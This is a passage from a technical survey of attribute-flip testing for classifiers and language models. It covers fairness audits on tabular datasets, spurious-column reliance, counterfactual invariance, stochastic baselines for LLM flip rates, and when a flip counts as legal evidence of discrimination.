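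The paper also tests whether each difference is statistically significant, which it describes as essential for evidence in court. At k = 15, 272 of the 288 differences are significant. The formula for the confidence interval resembles Themis's margin of error and has the same flaw at the extremes. If the bank refused everyone in the control group and approved everyone in the test group, the interval would run from 1.00 to 1.00, even though each group has only 15 or 16 people. The method also runs a separate test for each of the 1,712 women without correcting for the number of tests.

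On the law-school data, the gain over situation testing depended on the attribute. The paper invented an admission rule that combined grades and test scores and admitted 2.3% of applicants. With k = 15, the causal version found 256 cases among non-white applicants, compared with 33 for situation testing, but among women it found 78, compared with 77. In the assumed model, race has a large effect on grades and test scores, but sex has almost none. A woman's male counterfactual therefore has nearly the same record as she does, so the two methods select nearly the same men for comparison.

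A further test covered non-white women, because European law recognises discrimination on several separate grounds but not discrimination that arises from their combination. The method found 8 cases when each had to pass the tests for race and sex separately, and 130 when "non-white woman" was treated as a single category. Most of the 130 failed the separate test for sex, which was unlikely to find anything under this model. The number of cases found can therefore depend heavily on how the attribute is defined, even when the data and the admission rule stay the same.

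### Generating a new row

A generative model can create a counterpart for a person who has no close match in the data. The standard tool is a conditional autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the row from that list and a given value of the sensitive attribute. To create a counterfactual row, the tester encodes a man's record and decodes it with the sex set to female. The decoder can then change "husband" to "wife" without anyone writing a rule for it.

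However, the list of numbers can still contain traces of the old sex, which conflict with the tester's instruction. Dahal and Kacker argue that this conflict leads the decoder to make unnecessary changes to other columns. Their tool, TabChange, adds a third network trained to predict the person's sex from the list. The encoder is trained to make that prediction fail while still allowing the decoder to rebuild the row. If training succeeds, the list describes the person without revealing their sex, so the decoder has to take the sex from the tester's instruction.

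TabChange trains these networks only when the attribute's mutual information with some other column exceeds 0.1. Otherwise it just flips the attribute, which takes no time. For sex in the Adult dataset, training the networks took 46 minutes.

Dahal and Kacker compared the tool with a conditional autoencoder and a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. To change an attribute, it adds noise to a person's row, then removes it while steering the row toward the new value. Too little noise leaves the old relationships in place, and too much erases what was specific to that person. Researchers also use diffusion models for counterfactual explanations, as in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), but those rows are generated to change the prediction rather than the person's sex, so they can't be used to calculate a flip rate.

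The comparison covered 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. For each test row, a method scored a success if its counterfactual satisfied the constraints found in the data and was at least as close to the original as any other method's plausible row. Six of the results were as follows:

| Dataset and attribute | TabChange's method | Plausible rows | Average distance from original | TabChange's score | Best rival's score |
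|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Networks | 99.8% | 2.75 | 63.9% | 32.8% |
| Adult, race | Plain flip | 100% | 1.41 | 100% | 1.7% |
| ACS Public Coverage, sex | Networks | 99.1% | 4.52 | 1.5% | 97.4% |
| Bank Marketing, age | Networks | 96.7% | 6.66 | 3.8% | 85.3% |
| German Credit, sex | Plain flip | 45% | 2.00 | 45% | 37.5% |
| German Credit, age | Plain flip | 43% | 1.41 | 43% | 32% |

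TabChange had the highest score in 8 of the 11 cases, but five of those were plain flips. A plain flip changes only one attribute, so no other method can produce a row closer to the original, and the flip scores highest whenever the resulting row is plausible. In the six cases that used the networks, TabChange had the highest score in three.

A tool's score also depends on which other tools it is compared with. On ACS Public Coverage, a US census dataset about health insurance, almost all of TabChange's rows were plausible, but it scored only 1.5% because the conditional autoencoder's rows were also plausible and about half as far from the original rows.

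On German Credit, sex and age both pass the mutual-information check, so TabChange flips them directly even though fewer than half of the resulting rows are plausible. The check can miss patterns that involve several columns because it compares the attribute with one column at a time. The conditional autoencoder produced plausible rows for 85% of the records when changing sex and 79% when changing age, but their average distance from the originals was 7 to 8. Rows that far away may no longer describe the same applicant.

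Dahal and Kacker did not run a classifier on any of these rows, so their results describe the quality of the rows but don't show whether better rows would raise or lower a flip rate, or identify the affected people more accurately. An auditor who uses generated rows must also separate the effect of the attribute from errors in rebuilding the row. One way is to encode each man's record, decode it as a man again, and see how many predictions change. If 4% of predictions change when the sex stays the same, a 5% flip rate after changing it to female is weak evidence that sex matters.

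Rebuilding the row accurately does not show which columns should change. If men in the table work longer hours than women, TabChange's encoder has to remove the part of a man's hours that reveals his sex, and the decoder replaces it with hours typical of women. The network does this whether sex affects hours or both depend on something else, such as the year the person entered the survey. A lender's auditor might therefore see a man's prediction change because the generator shortened his working week. To check whether this is the cause, the auditor can restore the original hours in the generated row and rerun the classifier.

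## Testing reliance on spurious attributes

Developers also run flip tests on columns that raise no moral objection but may be spurious, such as a hospital code, a record identifier or a marker for a missing value. As with sex or race, a changed prediction proves the model uses the column. Reliance on race is already a reason to object, but a developer who finds reliance on a hospital code doesn't yet know whether it will do harm.

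### Use and spuriousness

KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest, asked entrants to detect breast cancer from features of medical images. The winning team noticed that the patient's ID number predicted cancer (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008, *Breast Cancer Identification*). Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had a malignant finding, compared with 1% of the 414 with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000 and 1.7% of the 1,044 with IDs above 4,000,000. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so testing on new rows from the same source did not reveal the problem. The organisers later explained that they had combined records from different periods to include more cancer cases. A flip test could have shown that a model used the ID, but only the organisers' explanation shows that the ID would be useless for predicting cancer in new patients.

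The tester would have to choose a new ID from a different range, because Perlich and colleagues gave their models the ID as one of four ranges, and another number from the same range would change nothing. Deleting the ID column would not have solved the problem, because a cancer model could still infer which group a patient came from using the image features. Using only the 117 image features of harmless spots, a simple model could recognise patients from the lowest ID range with an AUC of 0.865.

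Whether a missing-value marker stays useful depends on why values are missing. Doctors often skip a cholesterol test for patients who seem healthy, so a missing result can predict a good outcome. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated 20,000 patients and trained a logistic regression that included such a marker. On new patients whose results were missing for the same reasons, its AUC was 0.699. When half the results were missing at random, the AUC fell to 0.541. The model was the same in both cases, so flipping the marker in a given row would have changed its prediction by the same amount.

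Flipping the missing-value marker can also create an impossible row. If the software fills gaps with zero, changing "missing" to "measured" produces a patient with a measured cholesterol of zero. If it fills gaps with the average, the same change produces a plausible row.

A marker for whether doctors ordered laboratory tests can be worth keeping where medical practice is stable. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, a study of an early-warning score for hospital patients, such a marker raised the AUC from 0.831 to 0.849. Moving a model to another hospital is riskier. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that developers should normally expect worse performance at a new site, partly because each site's practices affect its data.

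### A planted column

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about a column's link to the outcome by adding a column themselves. Suppose they add a binary column that matches the label in 90% of training rows but only 50% of rows seen in deployment, regardless of what the other columns contain. The two labels are equally common. The other columns give strong evidence in 60% of rows, where they point to the right label 95% of the time, and weak evidence in the remaining 40%, where they point to the right label 60% of the time.

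| Model | Flip rate | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy in use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the planted column | 100% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Uses it only when other evidence is weak | 40% | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| Ignores it | 0% | 81% | 81% | 0 points |

The selective model, in the middle row, is right for 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 90% = 93% of training rows. In use, the planted column predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so the model's accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. A developer who checked accuracy only on data like the training data would choose this model, although the one that ignores the column is more accurate in use.

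For these three models, the loss is the flip rate multiplied by 40 points, so both measures rank them the same way. This holds because every prediction that flips copies the column, and the column becomes equally unreliable for all rows. Suppose instead that half the rows are planned admissions, where agreement falls from 90% to 70%, and half are emergencies, where it falls from 90% to 30%. Overall agreement in use is still 50%. A model that copies the column only for planned admissions has a flip rate of 50% and loses 10 points. The selective model has a lower flip rate (40%) but a larger loss (16 points) if its weak-evidence rows are spread evenly over both kinds of admission.

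The flip rate also doesn't measure how far the link between the column and the label will weaken. If the column still agreed with the label in 80% of rows in use, the selective model would be right 89% of the time, and removing the column would lower accuracy by 8 points. Using the column improves accuracy as long as it agrees with the label more than 60% of the time, because the other evidence is 60% accurate in the rows where the model relies on the column.

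Columns that do not cause the outcome often remain useful in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains. In every task, models that used all available columns were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both in the original domain and in new ones. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to hidden common causes, since a column with no effect on the outcome can still carry information about an unrecorded factor that does affect it.

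These results concern whole sets of columns, so they don't justify using a particular column such as the patient ID. They do show that "non-causal" and "unreliable in use" are different properties. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of a shortcut, and some define it as non-causal while others define it as unreliable. A developer who wants to know how a model will perform needs the definition based on reliability.

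### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the requirement that an irrelevant attribute should not affect predictions. Let Z be the attribute and X(z) the record we would have seen if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, except in cases with probability zero,

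f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If Z is a planted column that affects no other column, the definition means that an attribute flip never changes the output. But a hospital may affect other columns, for instance because its blood-testing machine reads high. A model could then ignore the hospital code and still fail to meet the definition, because the same patient would have had different readings at another hospital, and the model might have given a different output. When Z is a sensitive attribute, the definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

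We can't observe the record a patient would have had at a different hospital, so Veitch and colleagues work out what pattern a model that is invariant to the hospital must produce in observed data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

In diagnosis, the label causes the features, because a disease produces symptoms and test results. Suppose 60% of patients at a referral hospital and 20% at a local hospital have the disease. An invariant model should flag a larger share of patients at the referral hospital, since more of them are ill. Its predictions need to have the same distribution at both hospitals only among patients with the same disease status.

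In prognosis, the features cause the label, as when smoking and blood pressure lead to a later heart attack. If the hospital is linked to heart attacks only through an unrecorded common cause, such as local poverty, an invariant model's predictions must have the same overall distribution at both hospitals. Comparing only patients who had heart attacks would be misleading, because poverty can cause an attack in someone with low measured risk. These patients' measured risks can therefore differ between the hospitals even if the model is invariant. If the link instead comes from how the records were selected, and is purely spurious, the right comparison is again within each outcome.

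The overall comparison assumes that the features the hospital does not affect are also unrelated to it in the data. If one hospital's patients smoke more, a model that uses smoking will fail the check, and forcing it to pass would discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Passing does not prove invariance either, because the check compares groups of patients, while invariance is defined for each record.

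One study tested whether causal direction matters by planting a cue in the words "the" and "a" in product reviews and penalising models that broke one of two patterns during training. The penalty that matched the causal direction reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. The other penalty achieved 2.8% at best and damaged accuracy. On reviews with a natural spurious link, the mismatched penalty made one model more sensitive to the cue. These results support the claim that causal direction matters, though they come from text rather than tabular data.

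### The TabPFN stress test

*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* uses a planted column to test logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, TabPFN and a fine-tuned TabPFN on tabular data. In the training rows, the planted column averages 1 for positive labels and 0 for negative ones. In the altered test rows, it averages −1 for positive labels and still 0 for negative ones, which reverses the link between the column and the label. The table gives the flip rate, with accuracy after the change in brackets, averaged over five runs.

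| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | TabPFN | Fine-tuned TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 49% (49%) | 44% (54%) | 30% (68%) | 13% (87%) | 11% (88%) |
| Bank | 7% (90%) | 6% (93%) | 4% (94%) | 3% (97%) | 3% (97%) |
| Law school | 75% (19%) | 72% (23%) | 38% (56%) | 73% (21%) | 73% (21%) |
| Adult | 18% (74%) | 19% (74%) | 15% (77%) | 18% (75%) | 18% (76%) |

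The paper concludes that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, but the random forest had the lowest flip rate on two of the four datasets. On Bank, TabPFN's flip rate was one percentage point lower than the forest's, so the evidence for the conclusion comes mainly from Heart, which has only 303 patients. Fine-tuned TabPFN was 99% accurate on Heart in the study's ordinary test, which is unusually high for this dataset. If some test patients were also among the labelled examples, the model could have matched them on their other columns and relied little on the planted one.

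Flip rates from different datasets are not comparable here, because the planted column's average moves only for rows with positive labels. About a quarter of the people in Adult have a positive label, so a flip rate of 18% could mean that most of the predictions for that quarter changed. Most of the law students have a positive label, so far more rows can flip. The column's values also move to around −1, where there were few training rows, so the test partly measures extrapolation.

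Since the change makes positive rows look negative, most flips turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For every model and dataset, accuracy after the change is within eight percentage points of the share of predictions that stay the same. The experiment therefore can't show how well a flip rate predicts the loss of accuracy in settings where the two could diverge.

The researchers separately tested covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases between training and use, by removing 70% of certain groups from the training data, such as women with long working hours in Adult. They compared the results with those from unbiased samples of the same size (500 rows). On Adult, accuracy fell from 86% to 81% for both TabPFN and the random forest, and from 83% to 81% for logistic regression. On the other datasets, TabPFN's accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. This test changes who is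 in the training data, so it does not measure reliance on any particular column.

### Two other tests with known shortcuts

Few recent experiments on tabular data check a flip rate against a shortcut known in advance. The closest alternatives use models that predict numbers, so there are no classes to flip.

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, simulated data in which some columns carry a health signal and others carry an artefact of the hospital's equipment. The artefact correlates with recovery only through an unrecorded factor. They replaced the artefact columns with values from another hospital, measured the average change in the prediction, and divided it by the average change from replacing the health columns. A ratio above 1 means the model responds more to the artefact than to the health signal. The ratio's correlation with the loss of accuracy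 at new hospitals was 0.81 for TabPFN and 0.78 for a linear model.

But lower reliance did not always mean better predictions. In a setting with a strong artefact, Vlontzos and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the labelled rows they gave TabPFN:

| Labelled rows | Reliance ratio | Typical error at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled from all training hospitals | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Equal numbers from each hospital | 2.17 | 3.18 |
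| With added copies that carry another hospital's artefact values | 0.07 | 3.54 |

The added copies almost eliminated reliance on the artefact, but the error rose slightly. Equal sampling left the ratio above 1 and gave the lowest error.

No replacement test can separate the signal from an artefact if both are in the same column. When a blood reading rises by five units, the prediction changes by the same amount whether the cause is illness or a badly calibrated machine. A flip test likewise needs the suspect attribute to have its own column.

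*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tests models using a change that provably cannot affect the correct prediction. The models use a table of features describing an optimisation problem to predict which of two search programs will do better on it. Both programs use only the order of the problem's values, so stretching the scale changes many of the features but not which program wins. A model with all the features explained 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to unaffected features explained 45% on both. Testing only on the original problems would therefore have favoured the model that relied on the shortcut.

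### Screening on real rows

A developer can look for signs of reliance without altering any rows. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) examine cases where a cue is present but the true label differs from the one that usually accompanies it. A model that relies on the cue will still tend to predict the usual label, so they compare how often the model predicts that label in these cases and in cases without the cue.

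Among rows with a negative label, when the planted column wrongly points to "positive", the selective model predicts "positive" for 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100% = 43% of rows. When the column points to "negative", the model predicts "positive" for 0.6 × 5% = 3%. The 40-point difference equals the model's flip rate. The model that ignores the column predicts "positive" for 19% of these rows in both cases.

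The two measures agree because the planted column is unrelated to the other columns among rows with the same label. This is rarely true of real columns. For example, survivors at a referral hospital may have been sicker than survivors elsewhere, so a model without the hospital code could still predict death for a larger share of them. The screen would flag the code, even though flipping it could not change any prediction.

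Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the screen only as a filter. They then edit each text to remove the cue while keeping its meaning, and check whether the prediction changes. Of ten cues associated with labels in a set of sentence pairs, this second step confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa. The presence of one cue multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, but neither model relied on it. For tabular data, an attribute flip can serve as the second step. Their experiments all used text, so they do not show how often the screen raises false alarms on tables.

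The screen also needs enough rows where the cue and label disagree. With 1,000 rows, balanced labels and 90% agreement, only about 50 rows have a negative label and a misleading cue. With 99% agreement, there are about five. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that a shortage of such cases made model selection unreliable in image classification. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls sets of these cases "flip groups" and scores a model by its accuracy on the worst group, but the inputs in these groups are not counterfactual rows. Records from another hospital or a later period can supply more cases of disagreement and show directly whether the link between cue and label still holds there.

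## Flip tests on language models that read table rows

A large language model can classify table rows if someone first writes them out as text. The tester flips the attribute in that text and reads the model's written answer. The answer can change because of the wording or chance as well as the attribute, so the tester also needs to know how often it changes without a flip.

### From a row to a prompt

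Researchers call the conversion of a row into text serialization. In three formats that Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) compare in *Accept or Deny?*, a study of loan decisions, part of the worked row would read roughly as follows:

- JSON, a standard data format: {age: 38, sex: male, hours per week: 45}
- GReaT: age is 38, sex is male, hours per week is 45
- LIFT: A 38-year-old man works 45 hours per week.

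The prompt then adds a question, such as whether this person earns more than $50,000 a year, and asks for a yes or no.

As with one-hot encoding, the safest method is to change the value in the table and rerun the template. *Fairness of ChatGPT* (2023), an early test of this kind, changed only the sensitive feature of each test record. If the template produces full sentences, the pronouns must change too. In the Adult template that Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) use in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, the flip changes six words: "male" and five pronouns. Their template omits the relationship column, so the flip never describes a woman as a husband.

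Column names and the order of example rows can change a language model's answer, though they would hardly affect a conventional classifier. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested this in *Robustness is Important* by asking GPT-4o-mini to predict numbers from simulated tables with ten columns. Renaming the columns, such as from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed the average error by up to 82%. Reversing the order of the example rows changed it by up to 69%. In nearly all settings, such edits moved the predictions significantly more than running the same prompt twice.

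Tabular foundation models, which take the table directly as input, are less sensitive to column order. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), shuffling the columns still typically changed accuracy by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points, and by about 8 points on the worst datasets.

Azime and colleagues tested how the format of table rows affects loan decisions by ten language models. They used records from Ghana (614 applicants), Germany (1,000) and the United States (1,451), keeping a fifth of each dataset for testing. With JSON rows and no examples, none of the models predicted as well as a logistic regression. The GReaT and LIFT formats tended to improve the predictions but widen the differences between men and women. Adding up to eight labelled examples to the prompt improved the predictions further, but the effect on fairness varied between datasets.

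The study measured gaps between men's and women's approval rates, not flips, both among all applicants and among those labeled as deserving approval. With eight examples, the gap among deserving applicants exceeded 10 points for some formats in the Ghanaian data, but that test set has only about 120 people, so a few decisions could account for it. The German records come from German Credit, which does not reliably record sex, so the gaps there have no clear meaning. Some of the zero gaps are not reassuring either, because the models often approved or refused everyone, which would also produce a flip rate of zero.

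These results are a good reason to test the exact template the lender uses, though they don't establish how much a flip rate depends on the format.

### How often the answer changes without a flip

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" once and "no" the next time. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the base row with probability p and to the counterfactual row with probability q. Two runs of the base row disagree if one gives "yes" and the other "no", which has the probability

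p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

One run of each row gives a flip with the probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the attribute has no effect, p equals q and the two expressions are equal, so the expected flip rate is the rate at which repeated runs disagree. If p and q differ, the second expression equals the average disagreement rate of the two rows plus (q − p)², as in the formula of Bellibatlu and colleagues.

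The tester has to run the model repeatedly on both the base row and the counterfactual row. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 on the base row and 0.9 on the counterfactual row. Repeated runs then disagree 48% of the time on the base row and 18% on the counterfactual row, and the flip rate is 42%. If the tester compares the flip rate with the base row's 48% alone, the flip seems to have no effect, even though it raises the chance of a "yes" by 30 percentage points. The flip rate is 9 points above the two rows' average disagreement rate of 33%, and this excess equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities (0.3² = 0.09).

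Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this baseline for clinical decisions by running 16 invented cases up to ten times on six models. Depending on the model, between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of identical runs disagreed. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates. Within one model, the rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. A baseline measured on one model or decision is therefore a poor estimate for another.

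Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes a model always pick the most probable next word. This eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but the answers of a model on a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model. A tester should use majority voting only if the deployed system does, because voting changes the system under test.

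Repeated runs do not show how the model reacts to harmless changes in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that a flip test also needs a baseline of reworded prompts. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%.

The rewording should change about as much text as the flip does. For one question about patient care, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a smaller model's answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues compared the effects of edits with those of repeated runs and paraphrasing across 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit had more effect than repeated runs in 14 combinations, but in only two of those did it also have more effect than paraphrasing.

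A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which would set the baseline too high. This is easier to avoid with table rows, because reordering the fields, such as putting hours before age, doesn't change the facts.

A model may rely on the words for sex even if its flip rate is no higher than the rewording baseline. If its answers do not vary by chance, every flip shows that the decision depended on those words. Comparing the flip rate with the baseline tests whether the model is more sensitive to sex than to wording in general. Even then, an effect in one direction can be hard to see in the flip rate. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether biographies described professors or nurses, changing the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

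In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) reduce random variation in a different way, by using the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) for both versions of a patient. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 24 combinations of model and settings, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patient identities was significant after correction for multiple testing. But the share of runs in which the same reference patient received the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across those combinations. The null result for one combination is therefore weak evidence of how another would treat patients.

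### Flips with and without reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Pan and colleagues tested whether this reasoning changes the flip rate, using three open models with about 32 billion parameters each. They sampled 5,000 records each from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit-card defaults, and paired every record with an altered copy. They flipped sex in Adult and the credit data, and switched between "White" and "Non-White" in COMPAS. To get answers without reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning block. They set the temperature to zero.

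| Model | Dataset | Pairs kept | Flip rate without reasoning | Flip rate with reasoning | Flips removed | Flips created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Adult | 5,000 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 75 | 362 |
| Qwen3 | COMPAS | 5,000 | 2.9% | 6.9% | 143 | 344 |
| Qwen3 | Credit | 4,996 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 23 | 105 |
| QwQ | Adult | 5,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 152 | 443 |
| QwQ | COMPAS | 5,000 | 0.3% | 7.0% | 15 | 351 |
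| QwQ | Credit | 4,984 | 2.5% | 12.0% | 121 | 595 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Adult | 4,999 | 2.0% | 13.3% | 77 | 646 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | COMPAS | 1,430 | 0.3% | 12.5% | 4 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Credit | 4,995 | 0.2% | 9.7% | 10 | 483 |
| All | All | 41,404 | 1.7% | 8.6% | 620 | 3,508 |

Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine combinations, and from 1.7% to 8.6% overall. It created 5.7 times as many flips as it removed, but that ratio exaggerates the contrast because there were few flips to remove. Without reasoning, only 688 pairs flipped and 40,716 agreed. Reasoning removed 90% of the flips and made 8.6% of the agreeing pairs flip. Pan and colleagues calculate that created flips would outnumber removed ones in every combination even if reasoning changed the two answers in each pair independently. The rise in the flip rate is therefore more informative than the ratio.

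Flip tests run with and without reasoning also flag mostly different people. Of the pairs that flipped without reasoning, 9.9% also flipped with it, hardly more than the 8.6% of other pairs that did. A lender that uses a model with reasoning can't rely on a flip test run without it.

It is less clear how many of the new flips are specific to sex or race. Pan and colleagues point out that sampling cannot explain them, because the temperature was zero. But they don't report how often rewording a record flips the prediction, and any small edit could change a long chain of reasoning. On Adult, 754 of the created flips favoured the male version and 697 the female one, which is roughly what general sensitivity to wording would produce. QwQ's results on COMPAS are harder to explain that way, because in 269 of its 351 created flips the model predicted reoffending only for the version labelled "Non-White".

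Reasoning also made the models more confident in their conflicting answers. Among the pairs where reasoning created a flip, the average difference in the probability of "yes" between the two versions of the record rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 with it. Pan and colleagues cut the reasoning off at ten points and asked for an answer at each. One version usually kept its initial answer while the other drifted towards the opposite one. However, these probabilities depend on the reasoning the model had already written. A model could be almost certain at the end of each run and still reach a different conclusion after a slight rewording.

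Pan and colleagues also report a "group disparity", which rose in four combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one. They calculate it by comparing all the records in one version with the same records in the other, so it measures the size of the net flip rate rather than a gap between real groups.

A smaller replication with 1,000 records per dataset gave similar results for two models from other developers. Reasoning created 614 flips and removed 82.

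### Pairs with a missing answer

A conventional classifier always returns a class, but a language model may refuse to answer or write something that the software can't read as "yes" or "no". Pan and colleagues kept a pair only if the model gave a readable answer to both versions, with and without reasoning. This rule removed few pairs in eight of the nine combinations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill on COMPAS, it removed 3,570 of the 5,000 pairs, because the model refused to answer for most of the records when it did not reason.

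The 12.5% flip rate with reasoning therefore covers only the 1,430 remaining pairs, of which 179 flipped. The rate for all 5,000 pairs would be 3.6% if none of the missing pairs would have flipped, and 75% if all of them would have. The true rate is probably far from either extreme, but it could be well above or below 12.5% if the model tends to refuse a particular kind of case.

Dropping pairs can also hide an effect of the attribute. Pan and colleagues count 84,428 individual records with readable answers in both modes. The 41,404 complete pairs account for 82,808 of these, so the other 1,620 must come from pairs in which only one version qualified. Almost all of these pairs must belong to DeepSeek-R1-Distill on COMPAS, since the other combinations lost only 26 pairs in total. So in about 1,600 of that combination's 5,000 pairs, the model gave readable answers in both modes for one recorded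 race but not the other.

If these were all refusals without reasoning, counting a refusal as a third outcome would raise that flip rate from 0.3% to about 32%. Some of the changes may be due to wording, but a defendant whose case the software declines to assess may still be treated differently from one who gets an answer. An auditor should report refusals by group and count the pairs in which only one version gets an answer.

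### Flipping the example rows

Many prompts include labelled rows for the model to learn from, and tabular foundation models always need them. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes such a model's prediction as a function of two inputs, the labelled rows and the row to classify. A tester can flip the attribute in either input or both.

Suppose a model learns only from examples in which men earn more than $50,000 and otherwise similar women earn less. It then has to judge a row that describes a man.

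| What the tester flips | Row to be judged | High earners in the examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Man | Men | Above $50,000 |
| Only the row to be judged | Woman | Men | Not above $50,000 |
| Only the examples | Man | Women | Not above $50,000 |
| Both | Woman | Women | Above $50,000 |

The ordinary flip test changes the applicant's recorded sex only in the row to be judged. It shows whether the system, with the examples it actually uses, would then decide differently. Flipping sex only in the examples shows whether the link between sex and income in those rows affects the decision.

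Swapping "male" and "female" in both the examples and the row being classified tests whether the model has its own associations with those words. A model that learned only from the examples would give the same prediction, because the swap leaves every relationship in the table intact. If the prediction changes, the model may be drawing on something it learned before it saw the table, or reacting to the wording. This is a poor test of whether the model relies on sex, because in the table above it would miss a model that decides by sex alone.

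Some systems choose different examples for each applicant. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) select the most similar records of the same sex as examples. Flipping an applicant's sex in such a system would also replace the examples. Letting them change tests how the whole system treats the applicant, while keeping the original examples isolates the model's reliance on the applicant's recorded sex.

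Researchers have mostly altered the examples in the prompt to reduce group gaps, without measuring flips. One method in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) takes half of the examples from one group and fills the other half with copies whose sensitive attribute is flipped. If the copies keep their labels, the examples no longer link sex to income, but the model may still have associations from its earlier training. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023), reversing the examples' labels narrowed GPT-3.5's group gaps but made its predictions much less accurate. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) narrowed those models' gaps with little loss of accuracy by using only example rows whose sensitive attribute was hard to predict from the other columns.

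The choice of test records can make methods based on language models look fairer than they are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* that several earlier studies had used test sets with equal numbers of each group and label. Switching from realistic proportions to balanced ones improved these methods' fairness scores by 36% to 138%.

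## Whether a flip is evidence of discrimination

A flip shows that a classifier's output depends on the recorded sex or race, whether its input is a table or a prompt. Concluding that somebody has suffered discrimination requires further reasoning, which several philosophers and legal scholars reject.

### From a changed output to a wronged person

Suppose an employer's screening model rejects a woman but accepts the same record when a tester changes "female" to "male". If the employer acts on the model's output and the column records her sex correctly, the flip is strong evidence that her sex counted against her. To call it discrimination, we also need the premise that sex should not have affected this decision.

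Few people would dispute that premise in hiring, but it can fail in medicine. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, report, without endorsing the practice, that medical researchers accept the use of gender in areas such as prostate cancer screening. A model that recommends such screening should flip for nearly every man it selects, so its flip rate could far exceed that of a biased hiring model. Mossé and colleagues accordingly hold that a person's race must have caused her worse treatment for it to count as direct racial discrimination.

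The direction of the flip matters too. In the worked row from Adult, the man had a favourable prediction and lost it when his recorded sex changed, so he was not treated worse for being a man. The flip suggests that a woman with his record would get an unfavourable prediction, but the table may contain no such woman. To find people with a possible complaint, an auditor needs base rows whose decision changes from unfavourable to favourable, like the 0.90% of "harmed" decisions in Barach's hiring audit.

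### The but-for test

American courts often ask whether a decision would have been different but for the person's sex or race. Mossé and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on sex discrimination at work, in which the Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An attribute flip does this almost literally. A tester can rerun the model with the attribute changed, while a court can only infer what a manager would have done.

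The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, uses the same reasoning in its opinion *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The Office argues that a decision made without regard to a protected characteristic would be the same if the characteristic were different, so the lender cannot have made it "because of" that characteristic. A flip is direct evidence of the causal link this argument requires.

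The Office also holds that the characteristic must be "a conscious factor" in the lender's decision, which a flip cannot establish. A bank that bought a model without knowing its inputs might have a better defence than one that deliberately included a sex column, even if the two models had identical flip rates.

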